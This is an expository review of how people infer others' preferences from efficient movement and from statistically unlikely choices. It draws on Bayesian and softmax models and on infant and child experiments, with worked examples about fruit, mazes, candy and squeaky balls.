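# How people infer what others prefer: one efficiency principle or separate spatial and statistical cues

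## How watching a choice can reveal a preference

Preference inference is the everyday ability to work out what other people like from what they do. Psychologists study it in infants, children and adults. Economists and market researchers face a similar problem when they use purchases to estimate what buyers value. Suppose a fruit stall has a long table with nine apples at the near end, by the entrance, and a single pear at the far end. A woman comes in, walks past the apples and takes the pear. Most onlookers would conclude that she likes pears better than apples.

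The distance she walked is part of the evidence. She could have reached an apple in a couple of steps but walked the length of the table instead, so the pear must have been worth the extra walk to her. The pear's rarity is also evidence, because someone who didn't care which fruit she got and grabbed one blindly would get an apple nine times out of ten. Both cues suggest a preference for the pear in this scene, but either can occur without the other. If the pear were among the apples, it would still be rare but would no longer require the extra walk. If nine pears were at the far end and one apple by the entrance, she would still have to walk farther for a pear, though pears would now be the common fruit. Researchers have mostly studied distance and rarity separately, which leaves open whether people have one ability here or two.

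### Preference, reward and cost

A preference is a difference in how much a person values two options. It has a direction (pears over apples) and a strength (slightly, or enough to cross a room). The other terms follow Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*. Reward is what an outcome is worth to the agent, the person someone is watching. Cost is the time, effort or attention the action takes. Utility is the reward minus the cost. The agent's choice set is everything she could have done: taking any of the nine apples, taking the pear, or walking out with nothing.

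If the woman always takes the option with the highest utility, her walk to the pear implies that

reward(pear) − cost(long walk) > reward(apple) − cost(short walk),

and, after moving the terms around, that

reward(pear) − reward(apple) > cost(long walk) − cost(short walk).

The left side of the second line is her preference, and the right side is the extra walking, which an onlooker can see. So the onlooker learns which option she prefers and at least how strongly she prefers it. Since she could have left empty-handed, the onlooker also learns that the pear was worth more to her than the effort of the whole walk.

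If she had taken an apple instead, the inequality would point the other way, and we would learn much less about her tastes. She might like apples better, or she might like pears better but not enough to justify the walk. An onlooker who ignores cost will therefore confuse her choice with her preference. Cost also differs between people. The same walk is harder for someone with a bad knee, so if she makes it anyway, she must want the pear more. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that some features of costs and rewards are common to everyone: long distances cost more than short ones, and two cookies are better than one. An observer can take these features as known and attribute the rest to the individual.

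A goal is simpler than a preference. It is the state of affairs that an action aims at, which here is having the pear. An onlooker could name the woman's goal even if the pear were the only fruit on the table, with nothing to prefer it to. Researchers who study infants have to distinguish the two, because a baby may understand what a hand is reaching for without having any idea what the person likes. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* presents efficient movement and selective action (acting on one object when another was available) as separate cues to a goal, and suggests that selectivity could also lead an infant to infer a preference.

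### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

The inequalities are too strict for real onlookers. They require known costs and an agent who never takes second best. The models in this field replace them with probabilities, through Bayes' rule:

P(rewards, costs | action) ∝ P(action | rewards, costs) × P(rewards, costs)

The left side is what the observer wants to work out, which is how plausible each combination of rewards and costs is now that the woman has taken the pear. The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that she would take the pear if she had those rewards and costs. To calculate it, the observer has to use a theory of choice to predict her behaviour from them. The second factor, the prior, is what the observer believed before seeing her choose, for instance that most people enjoy sweet things and dislike wasting time.

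The prior also helps people choose between explanations that fit the same action. The woman may not care for pears and may simply enjoy walking past fruit. Her action alone cannot rule this out, because more than one combination of rewards and costs can always explain the same behaviour. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suppose that people first assume actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations when that assumption fails.

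The sign ∝ means "proportional to". It omits a step in which the observer divides by the probability of the action, averaged over all the rewards and costs she considers possible. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, use bags of candy to explain why this division matters. A person with almost any tastes would pick a bag of four different candies over a bag of one. That choice is likely if the person loves one particular candy in the bag, but it is nearly as likely under every other hypothesis, so the observer learns almost nothing from it.

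### A chooser who is usually right

What remains is the theory of choice that supplies the likelihood. The most common one is the softmax choice rule, which also goes by the names of Luce choice rule, logit model and Boltzmann policy. Better options get chosen more often, but not always:

P(option) = exp(utility of that option) / sum of exp(utility) over the choice set

Suppose for now that the table holds one apple and one pear. The woman values the apple at 2 and the pear at 5, but the short walk to the apple subtracts 1 and the long walk to the pear subtracts 3. The apple then has a utility of 2 − 1 = 1 and the pear a utility of 5 − 3 = 2. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(2) about 7.39, she takes the pear with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If she always maximised utility, she would take it every time. With two options, only the gap between the utilities matters, and when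 the gap is zero she is equally likely to choose either. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues divide every utility by a noise parameter, κ, which is 1 in this example. Halving κ to 0.5 makes her choice more reliable, raising the probability that she takes the pear to 0.88, while doubling κ to 2 lowers it to 0.62.

Now let an observer who knows the costs consider two hypotheses equally likely at the start. Either the woman likes pears (5 against 2 for an apple) or she is indifferent (2 for each). Softmax and Bayes' rule together give the following, with κ at 1:

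| What she does | Probability if she likes pears | Probability if she is indifferent | Observer's belief that she likes pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the pear, which is far away | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Takes the pear, which is as near as the apple | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Takes the apple; the pear is far away | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Takes the apple; the pear is just as near | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

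Seeing someone walk a long way for a pear raises the belief that they like pears from 0.50 to 0.86, while seeing them take one within easy reach raises it only to 0.66. Turning down a nearby pear is strong evidence that someone doesn't like pears, and turning down a distant one is weaker evidence, because they may like pears but not want to walk that far.

The same calculation explains the effect of rarity if each piece of fruit counts as a separate option. When nine apples and one pear are equally easy to reach, an indifferent woman takes the pear 10% of the time and a pear-lover takes it 69% of the time. An observer who sees a woman take the pear therefore puts the probability that she is a pear-lover at 0.87. With nine pears and one apple, seeing her take a pear raises that probability to only 0.52, barely above the observer's starting estimate. In the original scene, where the pear is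 both rare and distant, the probability is 0.94.

The softmax rule used in that last calculation oddly predicts that a pear-lover in the original scene will walk to the pear only 23 per cent of the time, even though it is her best option. This happens because the rule counts each of the nine apples as a separate option. Economists know the problem from a puzzle about buses, which Jern and colleagues discuss as a limit of their own model. A commuter can drive or take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The new bus should draw its passengers from the red one, but under softmax it also draws them from the car. An observer who relies on the rule will therefore infer a stronger preference for driving when a commuter turns down two buses instead of one. If the woman first decides between "apple" and "pear" and only then picks a particular fruit, the nine apples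 count as a single option, and the observer's belief falls from 0.94 to 0.86, the value for distance alone. How much an observer can learn from rarity thus depends on how they think the fruit was chosen. More flexible choice rules can allow for options that substitute for one another, but they require more computation.

One reason to assume that choices are noisy is that a person may misjudge her own utilities, most easily when two options are close. Another is that observers do not see everything that matters to her. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains that if a person always takes the best option, but part of each option's utility is hidden from observers and follows a Gumbel distribution, her choices will appear to them to follow the softmax rule exactly.

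Ordinary observers seem to make some allowance of this kind. Jern and colleagues showed 30 people eight pairs of choices between bags of candy and asked which choice in each pair was better evidence of a liking for one candy. They designed the pairs so that both choices would be equally informative if everyone always maximised utility. In one pair, the only difference was that a person had made the same choice more than once, which would reveal nothing new about a perfect maximiser. In all eight pairs, participants on average favoured the choice that was stronger evidence under the softmax model. The researchers do not think that this holds everywhere, and nobody, for example, expects a person to waver between ten dollars and twenty.

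### Three accounts of the observer

Competing accounts differ over which features of the scene people use and why. On the spatial account, people expect an agent to travel efficiently towards what it wants, so they infer what the woman likes from her path and how far she is willing to travel.

In the statistical account, people infer a preference by comparing the choice with the mix of items available. Choosing a rare item reveals a stronger preference than choosing a common one, because someone picking at random would seldom get the rare one.

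The single-principle account holds that both inferences, from spatial and from statistical cues, follow from the assumption that agents are efficient. Rare things usually take more trouble to get, so a person who goes to that trouble must want them. This is the reasoning of the naive utility calculus, the proposal that people intuitively treat others as maximising reward minus cost. *Sensitivity to the Sampling Process Emerges From the Principle of Efficiency* (Jara-Ettinger, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested this account against two-part rival accounts, using adults' judgments.

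All three are theories about the onlooker. Whether the woman herself weighed rewards against costs is a different question, and it needs different data. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) say they are describing people's intuitive theory of action, and they grant that utility theory fails to predict what people do in many important economic settings. They compare this intuitive theory with intuitive physics, which is wrong in detail but good enough for getting about in the world. Lucas and colleagues likewise call the assumption that people maximise utility a very good first pass at inferring preferences, while accepting that people may not always choose that way. Evidence that people choose badly therefore does not refute any of the three accounts, though it bears on whether onlookers reach the right answer. If the woman never noticed the apples, her walk shows no preference for pears over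 apples, but an onlooker who assumes that she saw them will still infer one.

The distinction, like much of the subject, goes back to the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider. Heider (1958), in *The psychology of interpersonal relations*, devoted a chapter to "The Naive Analysis of Action". In a passage quoted at the start of *The discovery of common-sense psychology*, he argued that an explanation of social behaviour must deal with common-sense psychology "regardless of whether its assumptions and principles prove valid". Attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour, grew out of that book. In 1965 the social psychologists Jones and Davis proposed that a choice reveals most when the chosen option has something the others lack, and reveals less the more attractions it combines. Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, used the term covariation for reasoning across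 many observations. If every customer walks to the pear, it is probably a very good pear, but if only this woman does, week after week, the explanation lies in her. These principles were stated in words, and they could conflict. Suppose one person picks a bag with a single candy and gives up little, while another picks a bag with that candy and a second one and gives up more. The first person's choice is evidence of liking that candy because the bag held nothing else, and the other's is evidence because of the larger sacrifice. People tend to think the first person likes the candy more, though attribution theorists could find no logical reason for this. Jern and Kemp, in *Decision factors that support preference learning*, derived the same answer from softmax and Bayes' rule. Someone who loves the candy is quite likely to choose it on its own, but less likely to choose it in a bag with another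 that she may dislike.

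## The spatial account: people read preferences from efficient movement

Before an observer can tell what someone likes from their movement, she has to see that the movement has a goal. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants do this with a single rule, the teleological stance. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) describes it as relating an action, the state it leads to and the constraints of the situation, on the assumption that actions reach goals by the most efficient means available. The earlier *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) gave a stricter version, in which a goal explains an action if and only if the observer sees no better justified way to reach that goal within the constraints of reality.

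An onlooker at the fruit stall can use the "if" to explain the woman's walk by the pear, because the walk is the shortest way to it. If she circled the stall twice before taking the pear, the "only if" would rule out the pear as an explanation for the circling.

The stance does not require attributing mental states to the woman. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "to get to the other side" mentions no mental state, whereas "because it wanted to be on the other side" does. They suggest that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and add wants and beliefs later, when they have to make sense of pretence or of people who act on mistaken beliefs. In this early form, the stance lets infants identify the pear as the woman's goal, but not judge how much she likes it.

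### What infants expect of a jumping ball

The founding experiment, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995), used habituation, a method in which researchers repeat an event until an infant loses interest, change something, and time how long the infant looks. Longer looking suggests that the infant did not expect what happened. The 12-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Then the rectangle disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Csibra and Gergely report the same result at nine months.

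Infants do not seem to need signs of life before they expect efficiency. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) recounts how several theorists had proposed that infants rely on cues in the motion itself, such as a circle starting to move on its own, which might make it look alive. But Csibra and Gergely obtained similar results after they removed all such cues from the animation.

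There are simpler explanations, though. Infants might know only that things travel in straight lines when nothing is in the way, or they might learn during the experiment that this particular circle jumps just high enough to clear an obstacle. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) designed three experiments, each with 20 infants about six months old, to rule out these explanations.

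In Liu and Spelke's first experiment, infants watched a red ball with eyes and a smile move towards a blue cone. A barrier dropped in front of the ball, which backed up and jumped over it. The barriers came in three heights, and the height of each jump matched the barrier. In the test, the barrier was much lower, and the ball cleared it with either a low jump or a high one like those the infants had already seen. Both paths were curved, so infants could not distinguish them simply by expecting the ball to move in a straight line. On average, they looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds and the low jump for 11.4 seconds.

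The second experiment tested whether infants just enjoy high, fast movement. The barriers landed beyond the cone, which made every jump pointless, and the difference in looking time disappeared (11.2 seconds for the high leap and 12.8 for the low jump). The third experiment began with these pointless jumps and ended with the test from the first. These infants had seen no efficient behaviour and had no chance to learn that the ball adjusted its jumps to the barriers, but they still looked longer at the high leap (12.5 seconds against 10.2).

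The third result is the most impressive, because it suggests that infants had the expectation before the experiment. The difference between the first two experiments is less certain. It was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but not after Liu and Spelke left out one infant with an outsized influence on the result (p = 0.081). The experiments also don't establish what infants count as cost, which could be the length of the path, the physical effort of the jump, or the mental effort of planning it.

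All these infants had at some point seen a ball jump for no good reason. In *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?*, Scott and Baillargeon (2013) identified two ways this could mislead researchers. Infants might track what agents usually do and look longer at anything unusual, with no notion of efficiency. Or they might think about efficiency only when strange behaviour prompts them to look for an explanation. The same worry applies to an experiment by Csibra and colleagues in which a screen hid the ground beneath the jump. Twelve-month-olds looked longer if the screen was removed to show that there had been nothing to jump over.

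Scott and Baillargeon therefore showed 48 infants, aged about 16 months, only ordinary actions. A woman sat behind two identical toy pigs and sometimes took the left one and sometimes the right, so she evidently wanted a pig and didn't mind which. A gloved hand then put one pig under a transparent cover, which the woman would have to lift off, and the other in an open container. Infants looked for 19.7 seconds if they saw her reach for the covered pig and 13.7 seconds if they saw her reach for the open one. The researchers also turned the covers or containers so that one pig was easier for her to get but no easier for the infant. Infants then looked for 17.9 seconds if she reached for the harder pig and 11.5 seconds if she reached for the easier one, so they were judging her effort rather than their own.

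A second experiment, with 32 infants, replaced physical effort with mental effort. Both pigs sat under covers, one opaque and one transparent, and the same movement would uncover either. Infants looked longer when the woman reached for the pig she couldn't see (14.1 seconds against 8.2). Scott and Baillargeon take this to mean that infants expect a hidden object to be harder for her to keep in mind.

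In one condition that bears directly on preference, an apple replaced one of the pigs, and the woman chose it every time. When the apple went under the cover that took extra work, infants looked longer if she chose the easier pig (18.1 seconds) than if she chose the apple (13.1 seconds). Infants showed the same reversal with the opaque cover. So they seem to expect people to make a small extra effort for something they prefer. The groups compared had only eight infants each, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

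Still, these infants were predicting an action from a goal or preference they already knew. They learned that the woman liked the apple by watching her choose it repeatedly, and the effort came afterwards. The spatial account also requires the reverse inference, from effort to preference. When Liu and Spelke wrote, they knew of no research on whether infants weigh effort and reward together in this way. Later experiments examined that question. Researchers had already worked out in detail how adults make the reverse inference, at least for goals.

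### From a path to a goal

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) expressed the teleological stance as a computer model. They asked people to watch a dot move through a maze and say where it was heading, then compared their answers with the model's. The maze was a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C, and a wall that rose from the bottom edge. In some versions the wall had a gap.

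The model starts with a planner, which takes a goal and returns the probability of every possible move. From any square the dot can stay put or step to one of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall blocks the way. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step √2, its length. Standing still also costs 1, so a rational agent doesn't dawdle, and the costs end when it reaches the goal. The value of a move is minus the total cost the agent can expect on the way to the goal if it makes that move. The softmax rule then turns values into probabilities:

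P(move | goal, maze) ∝ exp(β × value of the move)

Here β is the inverse of the noise parameter κ, so a high β means a reliable agent. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and Bayes' rule does the inversion:

P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already shown that a model of this kind could infer an agent's goal and predict the agent's actions after its surroundings changed.

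To see what happens at each step, suppose a woman stands on a smaller grid of floor squares, with an apple three squares north of her and a pear three squares east and two north. She can step only north, south, east or west, each step costs 1, there are no walls nearby, and β is 1. Assume the onlooker values each step as if the woman would take the shortest route from there on.

A step in the wrong direction then adds two steps to her path, the step itself and another to undo it. Softmax makes a wrong step exp(−2), or 0.135, times as likely as a correct one. If her goal lies straight ahead, one of the four steps is correct, with a probability of 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.135) = 0.71, and the other three have a probability of 0.10 each. If her goal lies diagonally, two steps are correct, with a probability of 0.44 each, and the other two have a probability of 0.06 each.

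An onlooker who starts with even odds sees her walk north, east, north and east again:

| Step | Probability if she wants the pear | Probability if she wants the apple | Odds of pear to apple afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. North | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 to 1 |
| 2. East | 0.44 | 0.10 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3. North | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 4. East | 0.71 | 0.06 | 34 to 1 |

The first step brings her closer to both fruits, but it makes the apple more likely because a woman heading for the pear could just as well have gone east, while one heading for the apple had only one good option. The second step takes her off the direct line to the apple and makes the pear the more likely goal. The third step is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probabilities stay the same. After the fourth, the probability that she wants the pear is 0.97, although she has not reached it yet.

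If a crate blocks the square just east of her starting point and she takes the same four steps, the first step no longer favours the apple, because she couldn't have gone east anyway, and the odds end at 55 to 1 instead of 34 to 1. The onlooker has to know what was possible as well as what happened, as the teleological stance requires. The odds also depend on how reliable the onlooker takes the woman to be. With β at 0.5 and no crate, the same walk yields odds of only 5.7 to 1.

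So far the onlooker has learned only where the woman is going. The onlooker can infer her preference by comparing the effort each option takes. At the fruit stall, the pear was two steps farther away than the apple, so she must value it more, by at least about the effort of those two steps. Baker and colleagues' models estimate the agent's most probable destination but not how much the agent values it, so their results support the spatial account of preference only indirectly.

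### How closely the model matched people

Baker and colleagues told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, each on its way to a goal. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings changed with the available routes, much as the crate changes the odds above. When the wall was solid, an alien that walked around it might have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap on the direct route to B, people who saw the same detour doubted that B was the goal, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

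The researchers compared three versions of the model, each with a different definition of a goal, with a simple rule of thumb based only on the latest move. In a second experiment, again with 16 people, participants saw the path first and then judged what the alien had been aiming at earlier. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgment, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues calculated it with a method that guards against a model scoring well merely because it is flexible.

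| Assumption about the agent | Goal judged during the path | Goal judged afterwards | New path predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit a subgoal first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model does badly because it has to treat every change of direction as noise. In the first experiment, it fitted best with a β of only 0.5, whereas the model with changing goals fitted best with a β of 2, which implies a more reliable agent.

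The rule of thumb uses only the latest moves, yet in the first experiment it scored 0.96, against 0.97 for the best planning model. The two make nearly the same prediction on most paths, because an agent going efficiently to one place is usually moving towards it. Their predictions differ when the latest moves are ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. In some mazes with a gap, for instance, the alien had gone around the wall, and its last few moves fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered that the alien had ignored the shortcut to B. The planning models reproduced this, but the rule of thumb rated A and B about equally likely. The first experiment's evidence that people weigh the whole path therefore comes from a small share of the trials.

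The third experiment separates the models much more clearly, and its logic is closest to that of the spatial account. When an alien repeatedly detoured through the same unmarked square, people expected it to do so again from a new starting point. They were more confident the further the square lay off the direct route, since a one-square detour might be an accident but a long one suggests that something is there. Only the subgoal model could apply this inference to a new route.

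No single model best matched people's judgments in all three experiments, and Baker and colleagues had to fit β separately for each. They suggest that people choose the type of goal that best explains everything they have seen in a given setting. They calculated that, in each experiment, the model that made the animations most probable also matched people's judgments best. This supports their suggestion, but they made it after seeing the results. All the participants came from one university's pool. The instructions told them where the goals were and that the dots were intelligent, but not that the dots preferred shorter paths. The models assume that people take this preference for granted, and Baker and colleagues call for direct tests of that assumption.

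The data also cannot show how people make these inferences. They may have a theory of how agents plan, or they may imagine themselves in the alien's place and use their own ability to plan. The model is compatible with both.

### Do people really take the nearer thing?

A long walk is weaker evidence of preference than the account supposes if people often pass a nearer object for no particular reason. Jackson (2013), in *Preference for the Nearer of Otherwise Equivalent Navigational Goals Quantifies Behavioral Motivation*, found that researchers in many fields assumed a preference for the nearer of two equivalent goals, although nobody had clearly demonstrated it.

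In his test, a participant stood near the middle of a hallway some 61 metres long, with one small ball on the floor to either side, then fetched one ball and came back. The balls lay between half a metre and three metres away for 72 people, and between three and 18 metres away for another 34. When the distances differed, people took the nearer ball in 1,258 of 1,590 trials, or 79 per cent. Only 32 of the 106 participants did so every time.

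The efficiency principle is thus a fair guide to behaviour, but people with no reason to prefer the farther ball still fetched it about one time in five. An observer who expected perfect efficiency would have inferred that they preferred it, even though the two balls were identical. A softmax observer allows for such lapses, though perhaps not enough. In the fruit-stall example, an indifferent woman took the distant pear with a probability of 0.12. If that probability were 0.21, as in Jackson's hallway, and nothing else changed, seeing her walk to the pear would raise the observer's belief that she likes pears to 0.78 instead of 0.86.

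The way choices varied with distance fits the model less well. If each metre lowers a ball's utility by the same amount, softmax choices should depend only on the difference between the two distances. Jackson found that the distance to the farther ball predicted the average choices much better, explaining 92 per cent of the variation, while the difference explained 63 per cent. People's choices also changed less with the difference than softmax predicts. According to his fitted curve for the difference, they took the nearer ball about 74 per cent of the time when it saved them half a metre and about 88 per cent when it saved 15 metres. A softmax chooser who took the nearer ball 74 per cent of the time at half a metre would take it 89 per cent of the time at one metre, and would almost never walk the extra 15.

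Some of this flatness comes from averaging over different people, since some participants never took the farther ball and others often did. The stakes were also low. Fetching balls in a hallway is dull, and participants may have walked farther for variety or exercise, which the experiment did not measure. People have more reason to avoid extra walking in daily life. Still, the results are evidence against inferring the strength of a preference from the extra distance alone. A long walk is evidence of liking, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the same person does when she has no preference.

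### What distance leaves out

Distance cannot distinguish between options that are equally far away. Suppose the woman stands in the middle of a ring of ten pieces of fruit, each three steps away, and walks over to take a pear. She has walked the same distance and passed up nothing closer whether the other nine are apples or pears. In both cases, an onlooker who goes by path length alone learns only that she was heading for a pear and that it was worth three steps to her. Yet her choice is much better evidence that she likes pears if the other nine are apples.

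To infer from the pear's rarity that the woman likes pears, the onlooker needs an idea of what she would probably have taken if she had no preference, and the length of her path does not provide one. Having the planner treat each piece of fruit as a separate goal, all equally probable at the start, doesn't help. That would lower the initial probability that she is heading for a pear when there is only one, so the onlooker would need to see more of her path to be convinced. But once she has the pear in her hand, her goal is certain, and the number of apples has no further effect.

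## The statistical account: people read preferences from uncommon choices

On the statistical account, an onlooker who sees the woman take a pear from the ring of fruit compares her choice with a random pick. That would yield a pear one time in ten if the other nine pieces were apples, and every time if they were pears.

A single pear is weak evidence of a preference, because events with a one-in-ten chance happen often. Several pears in a row are much harder to explain by luck, so in experiments testing this account, the person being watched usually takes five items.

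### Squirrel and the box of toys

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, introduced 3- and 4-year-olds to a puppet named Squirrel. Squirrel looked into a box of toys, took out five of the same kind, such as red discs, and played with them happily. Only the contents of the box differed between groups. The box held only red discs for one group, half red discs and half blue plastic flowers for another, and 18 per cent red discs and 82 per cent flowers for the third.

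The experimenter then laid out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time, so scores ranged from 0 to 2. Lucas and colleagues report that children picked Squirrel's kind of toy 0.96 times on average when the box held only that kind, 1.29 times when it made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up 18 per cent. Picking at random would give an average of 0.67, and 0.96 was not significantly different from that.

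The design rules out several simpler explanations. A child who only linked Squirrel with the toys he had handled would have done equally well in every group, since he always handled five red discs. So would a child who went by how happy Squirrel looked. Familiarity should have helped the first group most, because the red disc was the only one of the three toys they had seen in the box. Attraction to rare toys is also an unlikely explanation, because the yellow cylinder was rarer than the red disc, having not been in the box at all, yet children in the 18 per cent group chose the red disc about five times in six.

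The low score for the uniform box also fits how infants respond when someone reaches for the only toy present. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes an experiment by Guajardo and Woodward in which 12-month-olds repeatedly saw a woman reach for a teddy bear and ignore a ball. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer if she reached for the ball, which suggests that they expected her to choose the bear again. Infants did not attribute a preference to her if the bear had been the only toy there. Squirrel likewise had no other kind of toy to reject when the box held only red discs.

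### Five in a row by chance

Suppose that Squirrel doesn't care which toy he gets, and that the box is so full that taking a few toys hardly changes the mix. If red discs make up a share p of the box, he has a probability p of drawing one each time, and a probability p⁵ of drawing five in a row:

- 1⁵ = 1 for the box of red discs only
- 0.5⁵ = 0.03, or one in 32, for the half-and-half box
- 0.18⁵ = 0.0002, or about one in 5,300, for the box with few red discs

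In a smaller box, each disc he removes leaves fewer behind, so a long run is even less likely. If nine of 50 toys were red discs, he would draw five in a row at random about once in 16,800 tries.

The reasoning is that of a significance test. One assumes that only chance is at work, calculates how often chance would produce the result, and doubts the assumption if it would hardly ever do so. Kushnir and colleagues describe the children's evidence in these terms, as a violation of random sampling. Psychologists usually reject chance as an explanation when it would produce the result with a probability below 0.05. Five red discs from the half-and-half box, with a probability of one in 32, would therefore narrowly count as a violation too. But most people have had luck of that kind, and luck is a very poor explanation only when the box has few red discs.

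Bayes' rule shows how the evidence grows with each toy. Suppose the alternative to random picking is that Squirrel deliberately takes a red disc every time. Each disc then multiplies the odds in favour of deliberate picking by 1/p:

| Red discs taken | Odds of deliberate to random picking, 50% box | Odds of deliberate to random picking, 18% box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
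| 3 | 8 to 1 | 171 to 1 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 953 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 5,292 to 1 |

These odds assume that the child starts out undecided. In the uniform box, each disc multiplies the odds by 1, so the child learns nothing however many Squirrel takes. *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* predicts how the change of mind should affect the size of a child's pupils, which the researchers expected to widen at improbable events. The first few balls of a rare colour should surprise the child. Once the child decides that the person is picking that colour on purpose, more balls of that colour should no longer be surprising, but a ball of the common colour should be. The study concludes that young children use information about the person in this way to predict what she will do next.

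### From "on purpose" to "likes it"

A child who has rejected random picking knows that Squirrel took red discs on purpose, but not yet that Squirrel prefers them, because people pick things on purpose for other reasons too. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, mention that some objects may be easier to reach, or that somebody may have told the person what to take. Squirrel's happy play makes liking the natural explanation, but Squirrel played equally happily in every group.

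The calculation also doesn't measure how much he likes them. If Squirrel always takes the toy he likes better, he will take five discs whether he loves them or only slightly prefers them to flowers. To tell these cases apart, the child would need to know how often a Squirrel with a mild preference would take a flower, which the test of random picking doesn't provide. The econometric model that Lucas and colleagues fitted to the same scores does include preferences of different strengths.

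The rise in scores as red discs became rarer could reflect how sure the children were that Squirrel had any preference, just as easily as how strong they judged it to be. Suppose every child starts out thinking Squirrel is 20 times as likely to be grabbing toys at random as choosing on purpose. After he takes five red discs from the half-and-half box, the odds that he is choosing on purpose are only 1.6 to 1, so some children might remain unconvinced. After five from the 18 per cent box, the odds are 265 to 1, and nearly every child should be convinced. The average score would therefore rise from one group to the next even if no child could tell how strong Squirrel's preference was.

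### Reaching in or shaking the box

If Squirrel had been blindfolded, drawing five red discs from a box of mostly flowers would have been an unlikely coincidence and would not have shown what he likes. The statistical account therefore works only if observers consider the sampling process, or how the items were picked. Gweon and colleagues distinguish weak sampling, in which a person takes items at random from everything available, from strong sampling, in which she takes only items with a particular property, such as toys that squeak.

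Infants appear to grasp the difference before they turn one. The American Scholar's *Your Baby Is a Statistician* describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Stephanie Denison, who showed 11-month-olds containers with 60 ping-pong balls of one colour and 12 of another. An experimenter drew five balls of a single colour without looking, then revealed the container they had supposedly come from. According to Gweon and colleagues, infants of this age expect a random sample to resemble the container, but drop that expectation if the person has shown a liking for certain balls and is clearly choosing them. These infants already knew the person's preference and used it to judge the sample, whereas the children who watched Squirrel had to infer the preference.

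Gweon and colleagues went further and asked whether infants would work out the sampling process for themselves. They tested 130 infants, 15 months old on average, using boxes of 16 balls visible through a window. An experimenter took out one or more blue balls and squeezed each to make it squeak. Then she gave the infant a yellow ball, which made no noise, and the researchers counted how often the infant squeezed it in 30 seconds. Infants should squeeze the yellow ball more if they think all the balls squeak than if they think only the blue ones do.

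If an experimenter takes three blue balls from a mostly yellow box, she is unlikely to be picking at random. She is probably picking out the balls that squeak, and since she took only blue ones, the yellow ones probably don't. If the box is mostly blue, she could easily get three blue balls at random, so her choice is no evidence about whether the yellow ones squeak.

The researchers' model expresses this with three quantities. The share of blue balls in the box is β, the number of blue balls taken is n, and α is the probability, before any ball comes out, that the experimenter is picking only squeaky balls. If only blue balls squeak, an experimenter who picks squeaky balls is certain to take blue ones, and one who picks at random takes n blue balls with probability βⁿ. If every ball squeaks, picking squeaky balls is no different from picking at random, and the probability is βⁿ either way.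 The strength of the evidence that yellow balls squeak is the ratio of the two cases:

L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

If the experimenter picks three blue balls from a box that is one-quarter blue, and α is 0.5, L is 0.0156 / 0.5078, or about 0.03, so the yellow ball is very unlikely to squeak. If the infant knows that the experimenter is picking at random, α is 0 and L is 1, so the blue balls are no evidence against the yellow ones squeaking.

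| Blue balls in the box | What the experimenter did | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball | Average squeezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | Took three blue balls | 0.59 | 80% | 2.53 |
| 4 of 16 | Took three | 0.03 | 33% | 0.87 |
| 4 of 16 | Took three (another group of infants) | 0.03 | 38% | 0.75 |
| 4 of 16 | Took two | 0.12 | 47% | 1.35 |
| 4 of 16 | Took one | 0.40 | 82% | 2.12 |
| 4 of 16 | Took one and squeezed it six times | 0.40 | 82% | 2.41 |
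| 4 of 16 | Turned the box over and shook out three | 1.00 | 76% | 3.53 |
| 12 of 16 | Searched for three, smiling at each | 0.42 | 73% | 2.13 |

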